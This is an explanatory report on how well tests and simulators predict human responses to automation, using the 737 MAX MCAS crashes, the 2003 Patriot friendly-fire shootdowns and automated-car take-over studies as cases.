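The aircraft had the same fault on its next flight, which left Jakarta on 29 October with a different crew. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. The crew countered the first two MCAS movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew trimmed against it every time but did not fully cancel the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The NTSB's account does not mention the crew using the cutout switches.

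Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same problem. Shortly after lift-off, their left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain cancelled only part of the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and the nose dropped.

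No two crews responded in the same way, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew who landed safely reached the right procedure only after several MCAS movements. Part of the difficulty may have been that the fault was intermittent. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, stopping when the pilots trimmed and starting again five seconds later.

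The three flights show that Boeing could not count on an immediate, correct response, but they are far too few to estimate how often crews would recover. One of the three crews recovered, and even if the flights were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true recovery rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent.

The flights also do not prove that the alarms delayed the crews, because there is no MCAS misfire without alarms to compare them with. The NTSB relies partly on wider research indicating that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their responses. It also cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped that crew work out that their airspeed probes were blocked.

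### The scenario or the pilots?

Another possible explanation is that Boeing tested the wrong people. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, reports in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) that manufacturers typically assign early development work to graduates of test pilot schools. These pilots have flown many types of aircraft and learn to identify assumptions about how ordinary pilots will respond. But their opinion of what an airline pilot would do is still a prediction, and GAMA considers airline pilots the closest substitute for the eventual users.

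The NTSB does not say who the pilots in Boeing's simulator were. If they were company test pilots, the simulator test and the real flights differed in two ways at once:

| | Company test pilots | Airline crews |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer movement alone | Boeing's hazard test | No known test before the crashes |
| Stabilizer movement with alarms | No known test before the crashes | The three flights |

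Two of the four combinations are missing, so no one can calculate how much of the failure came from the scenario and how much from the choice of pilots. The pilots' expectations probably differed too, because pilots who are assessing a hazard know that something is about to go wrong.

The evidence is much stronger for a flawed scenario than for an unrepresentative choice of pilots. The NTSB established from Boeing's own account that the test left out the alarms. Blaming the choice of pilots means assuming that they were company test pilots and that airline crews would have done worse in the same scenario. Changing only the pilots would also have been a poor solution, because airline pilots in Boeing's simulator would still have faced just one clear symptom. Adding the alarms would have tested the right problem, although skilled test pilots might have coped and left the rating unchanged.

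### Training, maintenance and crew actions

The NTSB's 2019 report did not fully explain the crashes. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said when announcing it that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. According to the report, training, operations and pilots' previous experience can all affect how well they respond to a failure.

Maintenance also mattered. After the first Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the stabilizer movements or the stick shaker. Indonesia's 2019 final report on the crash found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and that nobody had caught the error during installation.

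American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed openly about the second crash. In their final report, published in December 2022, the Ethiopians blamed MCAS and described its effect as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered using the procedures available at the time. It criticised their use of electric trim and management of engine thrust, and said that the airline had not prepared its pilots properly after the first crash. The Ethiopians suspected that the sensor had an electrical defect from manufacture, while the Americans thought that something had struck it, most likely a bird.

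Boeing's forecast was wrong even if the NTSB is right about the crew. It predicted what pilots would do, so a crew that could have recovered but did not is still evidence against it. The disagreement matters more for the remedy, because better training might make Boeing's assumptions more accurate if poor preparation was the main problem. But the hazard rating applied to the aircraft wherever airlines flew it, so it needed to hold for crews with ordinary or even weak training. The first Lion Air crew did show that recovery was possible with the alarms sounding.

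### What regulators have changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One would require Boeing to consider how every possible alert might affect pilots' responses, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. Another would extend that requirement to the makers of all other airliners certified in the United States. In a third, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. In two more, it asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then make those methods part of certification. In the last two, it asked for design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure needs attention first, and for a requirement to install such systems.

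In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe evaluated new pilot training for the MAX in a simulator at London's Gatwick airport, using airline crews with varied experience. The FAA approved the training and a modified MAX that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so safety depends much less on the crew.

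That was a better sample of operators, but those crews had almost certainly heard of MCAS by then, so their performance cannot show how an unsuspecting crew would have reacted in 2018. A good safety record since the redesign would not show that the old assumptions were right either, because far fewer crews should ever face the situation.

Changes to the general rules have come more slowly. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to review and update its requirements on human factors in the cockpit. The following February, the FAA (2021) was starting to review existing research on how long pilots take to respond to alerts. A special committee on aircraft certification had recommended testing scenarios with multiple failures, with trained pilots who resemble the eventual users, which would address both weaknesses. According to the FAA's (2022) response, the committee also found that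 safety assessments could take better account of how people and machines interact.

New requirements for these assessments took effect in September 2024 under the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule deals largely with hidden failures and with inconsistent standards for different aircraft systems. It lists four earlier NTSB recommendations as addressed, but none of the seven from 2019.

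The guidance accompanying the rule, AC 25.1309-1B, comes closer to what the NTSB wanted. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure should verify that pilots will recognise the warning signs and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. It should also consider how one failure can affect several systems, and the guidance specifically mentions sensors that supply more than one system.

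The manufacturer can begin with a review by specialists, whose conclusions "may need to be confirmed" in a simulator or aircraft if the situation is complex. If the warning signs seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can assume in its safety analysis that the crew's action will succeed. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, and a joint FAA and industry study found in 2002 that no methods existed for doing so. As a result, the manufacturer could treat an action that 95 per cent of crews would complete in time the same as one that every crew would complete.

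Existing guidance calls for a representative group of test pilots, but GAMA found in December 2025 that neither regulators nor industry had published detailed criteria for selecting one. It proposed voluntary criteria and acknowledged that recruiting such a group can be difficult and expensive. Research on new standards for cockpit alerts had not started by October 2024, when a subcommittee advising the FAA (2024) urged that it begin as soon as possible and warned that it might take several years.

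In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of its certification standards for airliners. The FAA's summary describes the proposal as deregulatory and as addressing some NTSB recommendations, but does not mention assumptions about pilots' responses. In mid-September, the only final rule listed in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) concerned cockpit voice recorders.

Ryan (2026) reported in October, in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, that the FAA had certified the MAX 10, the longest version, and that the certification triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a law passed in December 2022, these requirements include an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

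## Patriot missile crews: training, testing and friendly fire in 2003

Boeing's forecast was wrong because its pilots never experienced the full effects of a sensor failure in the simulator. The US Army had better information about Patriot, its main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misidentified what it was tracking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three people.

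### Who decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van-mounted control station where two people run the engagement. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so threatens the battery. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

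John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley writes that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, although in principle the crew always has a veto. Operators also had little information on which to base a veto: a symbol on a screen, whether there was an IFF reply, and whatever other units told them.

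Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are easier to make. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that the software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army told units not to use automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was confident in the system after the war.

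### The two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Board of Inquiry's findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, checked for an IFF reply and got none. They fired because the object met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

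The Board found many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

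The crew's decision was therefore only one part of the failure, though the Board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The Board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the time at under ten seconds.

US Central Command found no negligence in a Patriot crew's downing of an allied Tornado jet. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

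Commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, a step meant to allow a second check before firing. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its ship from central Iraq, killing the pilot.

According to Central Command's explanation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the Navy jet for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. A second battery then misidentified the jet too. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

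In Hawley's account, by contrast, radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

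The accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to fire. Either way, the agreement between the batteries and the command post was weaker evidence than it seemed. They belonged to the same system and were exchanging reports, so their information was not independent.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. *60 Minutes* counted three friendly targets in twelve uses, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). The extra case is probably one in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

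The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It considered eight of the nine interception attempts successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every incoming missile. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

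Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. If Patriot engages every enemy missile correctly and shoots at friendly flights at that rate, and there are *r* friendly flights for every enemy missile, then the share of its engagements that are against friendly aircraft is *r* ÷ (*r* + 20,500).

| Friendly flights per enemy missile | Share of engagements against friendly aircraft |
|---|---|
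| 1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 4,556 (Iraq, 2003) | 18% |

The machine and its crew are equally accurate in every row. In an exercise with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, almost every engagement would be correct, so trusting the software would look like good judgement. In Iraq, the same trust led to errors in nearly one in five engagements.

The software probably misclassified aircraft at a rate far above one in 20,500, because that figure includes only mistakes that ended in a launch. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* that crews saw false missile tracks, some of which were really American aircraft. Crews must have held their fire on at least some of these. Without knowing how many, we can't use the shootdowns to estimate how often crews caught the software's errors.

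### What crews learned to expect

According to the British Board, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

Hawley found that the Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, by having them memorise routines. Its evaluations tested those same routines, so crews who performed them well believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 war.

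If nearly every missile symbol in a drill represents a real missile, the crew's best strategy is to accept the system's classification and fire quickly. They can get top marks without practising the judgement they are there to provide. Psychologists call the resulting over-reliance "automation bias".

The mix of events in a test affects what operators expect, and therefore how they behave. Crews in NASA's collision-warning tests received far more advisories than pilots do in service, so they were probably unusually alert. Patriot drills, by contrast, included too few false alarms to make crews suspicious.

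Training that copied the mix of events in Iraq would be poor training, because crews would watch thousands of friendly flights for every missile. The general who commissioned Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Crews need many more false alarms in training than they would meet in war. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that training should include "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". But if a test includes as many false alarms as training does, crews will look for tricks, and the results may overstate how often they would catch an error in service.

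The British and American inquiries agree that training was part of the problem, but it is uncertain how much the drills contributed to the shootdowns. No differently trained crews faced the same tracks, and better training might not have saved the Tornado, because its IFF unit was not working and the battery had poor communications.

### The forecast that went unused

The Army had good reason to expect these mistakes. According to Hawley's 2007 review, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the findings were not incorporated into crew training, tactics or operating procedures. The Defense Science Board reported that IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a robust fix. There were also anecdotal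 reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991.

Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 on what automation research implied for air defence, and discussed the danger with Patriot's developers, but says he "got nowhere". After the shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published an expanded version in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).

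So the forecast was available, but the Army did not use it. It covered the kind of error to expect, but not how many errors there would be. Hawley says human-factors specialists are good at predicting the kind of error but very weak at predicting the number.

The tests also did not measure how often crews would catch the software's errors. The chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft is the chance that the software misclassifies it, multiplied by the chance that the crew then fails to stop the engagement. As an invented example, if the software misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000, crews who caught 99 per cent of the errors would shoot at one flight in 100,000, while crews who caught half would shoot at one in 2,000. The tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified friendly aircraft. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for these errors, and Hawley writes that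 nobody ever tested that assumption. To test it, the Army would have had to show crews a mix of real missiles and misclassified friendly aircraft, and count how many of the aircraft they rejected as targets.

Most of this account comes from one man, who had a personal stake because the Army had ignored his warning. He also gives no figures for how often the software failed in tests. But he also criticises his own profession, whose assessments of Patriot concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires and never covered whether crews could supervise the automation. The Defense Science Board's findings on IFF independently support the claim that the Army knew of serious identification problems before the war.

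Training problems persisted partly because no one was required to fix them. When an Army test finds a hardware fault, the programme's manager must produce a plan to fix it before the equipment can be released. Hawley found no such rule for training faults. The Army's independent evaluator judged that it could inform the commands responsible for training but not order them to respond. Developers could therefore dismiss a problem with crews' performance as a training issue to fix later, and it usually went unfixed.

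A test result is useful only if a different result would lead to a different decision. In 1984, early doubts about Patriot's software led the Army to tell units to avoid automatic mode. After 1991, the Army was committed to automatic mode regardless of what later tests found. It had a good reason, since semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles. But it could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile to suit the Iraqi threat, or taught crews how to check a doubtful classification.

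### Reforms and later evidence

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but it also left Patriot unable to respond quickly to a missile, though no more missiles came.

In its public response, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army emphasised that Patriot had destroyed all nine missiles it engaged, and described operators' training as extensive and "highly realistic". It also announced software that was better at identifying objects, and satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters.

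For the next major test, a unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 with new software and a larger command post intended to give decision-makers a fuller picture. Hawley, whose team helped with the evaluation, reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance, so evaluators could not distinguish weaknesses in the software from weaknesses in the crews. Test planners also rescripted some events to work around what the crews couldn't do, which made the test a poorer guide to combat.

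An Army evaluation concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. Even after three friendly-fire deaths, the decision to release the software did not depend on the evaluation. According to Hawley, the release request mostly ignored the problems with crews' performance. His team came under heavy pressure to support the release on the promise of later fixes.

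In 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, had added more oversight of decisions to fire, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

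In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against an Iranian missile attack, with no American or Qatari casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Janes cites a Qatari general's count of 18 interceptions out of 19 missiles. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*, General Caine describes a lieutenant of 25 or 26 directing the engagement after years of deployments without knowing when an attack would come. The result shows that crews can respond well after a long wait, but it gives little evidence of whether they would recognise a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

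Friendly fire has continued in the region, though the best-known recent cases do not involve American Patriot crews. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, lists an F-16 that another American aircraft shot down in December 2026, three F-15Es lost to Kuwaiti air defences in March 2026, and an F/A-18 that an American cruiser shot down in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected of shooting down the F-15Es.

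That may mean Patriot crews have become better at catching errors, or it may reflect tighter rules on firing. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot, and a crew that needs permission to fire has fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. To separate these explanations, the Army would need to record how often the software misclassifies friendly aircraft and how often the crew notices before anyone else intervenes.

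## Drivers taking back control from automated cars: simulator, test track and road

Patriot crews had at most a minute to overrule their software, but they were watching it. The driver of an automated car may have only a few seconds to take over, and may be reading when the alert comes. Researchers have measured drivers' responses in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. In the few experiments with real cars, drivers have often responded faster, and driven better afterwards, than the simulator results suggested, but those experiments usually differed from the simulator studies in other ways too.

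### The take-over task

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. At Level 3, the driver may read or play a game until the car issues a take-over request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the automation can no longer handle the situation, for example because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. The take-over time is how long the driver takes to steer, brake or press a button in response to the request.

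Before a car goes on sale, its designers have to choose how much warning it will give the driver, so they need a forecast of take-over times. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) calculate in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour must detect an obstacle 233 metres away to give its driver seven seconds. If the driver takes over after three seconds, the car has already covered 100 of those metres.

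A very long time budget for taking over would require longer-range sensors, and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve when the budget exceeds what the driver needs, but get worse when it is unnecessarily long.

Designers also need to predict how well drivers respond. A driver can take the wheel within a second, which is an excellent take-over time, and still swerve dangerously into the next lane. Researchers therefore measure how harshly drivers brake and steer, and how close they come to obstacles.

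### Five studies with real cars

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device, and 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available to take over. They were one second faster on their second take-over than on their first.

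Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times did not depend significantly on how realistic the simulator was. However, they put the five real-car studies in the same category as 40 that used simulators on moving platforms, so the result is weak evidence about whether drivers respond differently in a real car.

Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds in 1,143 take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers. They conclude that take-over times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained professionals whose job was to watch the road, so in any setting they should take over faster than a volunteer reading a book.

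de Winter and colleagues doubt that the standard experiment resembles automated driving at all, although they have run such experiments themselves. The median session lasted 36 minutes, often with several take-overs, so drivers had little chance to become drowsy. They also suspect that researchers favour budgets of five to seven seconds partly for convenience. With a shorter budget, some participants would crash and spoil the data, and with a longer one, response times would vary too much.

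### What Eriksson and colleagues correlated

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared take-overs in a simulator and on the road. Twenty-six people drove a simulator built around a full Jaguar cab. Twelve others drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways, with a safety driver beside them. In both settings, a screen and a computer-generated voice told drivers every 30 to 45 seconds to take control or hand it back to the car. There was no emergency, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

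| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Slowest response when taking control | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

Drivers took control about a second and a half faster on the road than in the simulator, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. But Eriksson and colleagues found that simulator and road times correlated at 0.97 for taking control and 0.96 for handing it over, and concluded that there was strong evidence of relative validity.

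Different people drove in the two settings, so these correlations can't compare each driver's simulator time with their road time. The researchers matched each motorway driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience, then randomly discarded some responses so that both members of a pair had the same number. They pooled the times from each setting, sorted both lists from fastest to slowest, and correlated them. This paired the fastest simulator response with the fastest road response, no matter who made them.

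Any two lists of numbers rise together once they are sorted. Here are invented times for five drivers who each drove in both settings:

| Driver | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| B | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |
| C | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| D | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| E | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |

The correlation between the columns is −0.16, so a driver's simulator time barely helps predict the same driver's road time. Sorting each column separately raises the correlation to 0.999.

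Sorting is a valid way to compare the shapes of two distributions. The 0.97 shows that both settings produced a similar pattern, with many fairly quick responses and a few very slow ones. It does not show that people who are slow in the simulator are slow on the road, or that the simulator ranks designs correctly.

Median times show that drivers were slower to take control than to hand it over in the simulator, but slightly faster on the motorway. The motorway difference is only a tenth of a second and may be due to chance, but this small test of ranking doesn't support relative validity.

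The controls may explain some of these differences. Simulator drivers pressed a button on a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and experience with features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, because earlier studies had found that people also operate other in-car controls faster on the road. This experiment cannot separate the effect of the road from that of the touchscreen, although drivers may well hurry when the danger is real.

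Simulators could also underestimate response times. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which describes two simulator experiments, warns that drivers may respond more slowly in real life, where requests to take over are rarer and follow longer periods of automation. Eriksson and colleagues' motorway study could not test this because its drivers never waited more than 45 seconds for a request. Like airline pilots with collision warnings, car drivers may respond differently after months without a request.

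### On a test track

On a test track, researchers can stage hazards that would be unacceptable on a public road. They often use a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which someone in the back seat drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, used such a car to study how well people drive just after taking over. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a track at up to about 70 kilometres per hour and steered through a mock road-work zone marked with cones. They did this after driving manually, after 4.5 minutes of automation and after 14 minutes. During automation, they played a game on a tablet.

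Nobody crashed. After automation, drivers began steering 3.2 to 3.4 seconds before the first cone, slightly earlier than the 3.0 seconds in manual driving. In simulator studies, drivers had steered later after automation than in manual driving. Peak accelerations were higher after automation than in manual driving, as in the simulators, but the difference was smaller. They were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high, compared with 1.7 to 3 times in two simulator studies.

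But the track experiment also asked drivers to take control earlier than those simulator studies did. The request came several seconds before the obstacle appeared, rather than just as it appeared, so nearly all the drivers had taken control by the time they saw the cones. They had also practised the manoeuvre. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from the real car and how much from the earlier request.

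The take-over times were close to what simulators would predict. For a ten-second budget, Zhang and colleagues' analysis implies an average of about 3.20 seconds, and the track average was 3.22. The match is partly luck, because a small detail of the controls affected the track times. After the long automated drive, four people failed at their first attempt to take over because they did not hold down two steering-wheel buttons for the required 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average after that drive falls from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds.

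A second experiment, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza's *It's about time!* (2022), used a more dangerous obstacle. 48 Volvo employees drove for half an hour before the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. Some had been using adaptive cruise control, and the others had been using automation that issued a request to take back control either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Everyone avoided the balloon car. Drivers who got the 18-second request braked first, while those who got the 9-second request responded slightly later than the cruise-control drivers.

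In an earlier track experiment with the same scenario, drivers supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system that gave no warning, and about a third of them hit the balloon car. Severe failures can therefore happen in real cars too. The timely request to take over probably explains much of the perfect record in the later experiment.

*Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track* (Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues, 2021) used real automation instead of a hidden driver. Twenty-two people each faced four critical take-overs while reading on a handheld device or doing a listening task. They reacted significantly faster than drivers in simulator studies, and the type of task barely affected their reaction times. But they controlled the car worse and got into more safety-critical situations after using the handheld device than after the listening task.

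Simulator studies had also suggested that handheld devices are a problem, but mainly because they add more than a second to take-over time. A designer relying on that measure would have expected a large difference in reaction times on the track and overlooked the loss of control afterwards. The track experiment had only 22 participants, so it may have missed a moderate difference in reaction times, but one as large as in the simulators should have been easier to see.

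Pipkorn and colleagues suggest running the same experiment in a simulator and on a track to isolate the effect of the setting. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing could be an intermediate step. The driver sits in a real car on an empty track, while a computer adds simulated traffic to the driver's view or the car's sensor data. Comparing this with an ordinary simulator would help show how much real motion matters, although drivers would still know the simulated traffic couldn't hurt them.

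### In real traffic

*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 drivers in a Wizard of Oz car in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The drivers took back control faster with practice, as drivers do in simulators, and automation had almost no effect on how they drove afterwards. But these were routine take-overs in congested traffic, so the results do not contradict simulator results about emergencies.

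In Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues' *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), 30 people each received four requests on public roads, and all of them switched off the automation within ten seconds. Their responses depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had.

Drivers can switch off the automation before they are fully attentive. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports that drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of take-over time would not show this.

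### The Vienna comparison of lane guidance

None of these experiments put the same people in both a simulator and a real car. Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) did so in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, but they studied drivers' opinions rather than take-overs. They had 22 professional drivers rate two lane-guidance systems, one that steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane and one that keeps it near the centre. The drivers tried both in a real car on a proving ground, and then in a simulator with a moving platform and the same control software.

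The overall ratings for interaction, safety and performance did not differ significantly between the car and the simulator. This is not enough to show that the simulator has absolute validity for these ratings, as Wei and colleagues conclude it does, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. With 22 drivers, a test like theirs would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time. To establish absolute validity, they would have to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the true difference is smaller.

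Three of the more detailed ratings did differ between the simulator and the car. Drivers felt that the lane-departure system intervened more weakly and was easier to override in the simulator. They also found the lane-centring system more consistent there, perhaps because the simulated road lacked the real road's sideways slope. For all three ratings, drivers who gave higher scores in the car also tended to give higher scores in the simulator, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence of relative validity.

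These correlations are more informative than those of Eriksson and colleagues because they compare each driver's ratings in the car with the same driver's ratings in the simulator. They show that drivers' opinions are fairly consistent, but finding out whether the simulator ranks designs correctly would require testing several versions of each system. An engineer who strengthened the lane-departure system until it felt right in the simulator might make it too forceful in the car.

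### Cars in ordinary use

The largest body of recent evidence comes from everyday driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected video and vehicle data on 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They analysed 6,206 in detail, leaving out those where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

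In 65.6 per cent of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged. Many of these drivers had no request to respond to, so they had no take-over time in the usual sense. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis in which humans initiated three-quarters of about 160,000 disengagements in self-driving test cars. Simulator studies mostly measure how quickly drivers obey a request, whereas these drivers had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

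The danger also often continued to grow after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision (the distance to that vehicle divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. An experiment that stopped measuring at disengagement would usually miss the most dangerous moment.

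These figures alone are not enough to validate a simulator. The drivers had fitted their cars with equipment running openpilot, an open-source driving system, and may be keener or more skilled than typical owners. The data also include only take-overs, so they can't be used to measure how often drivers should have intervened but did not.

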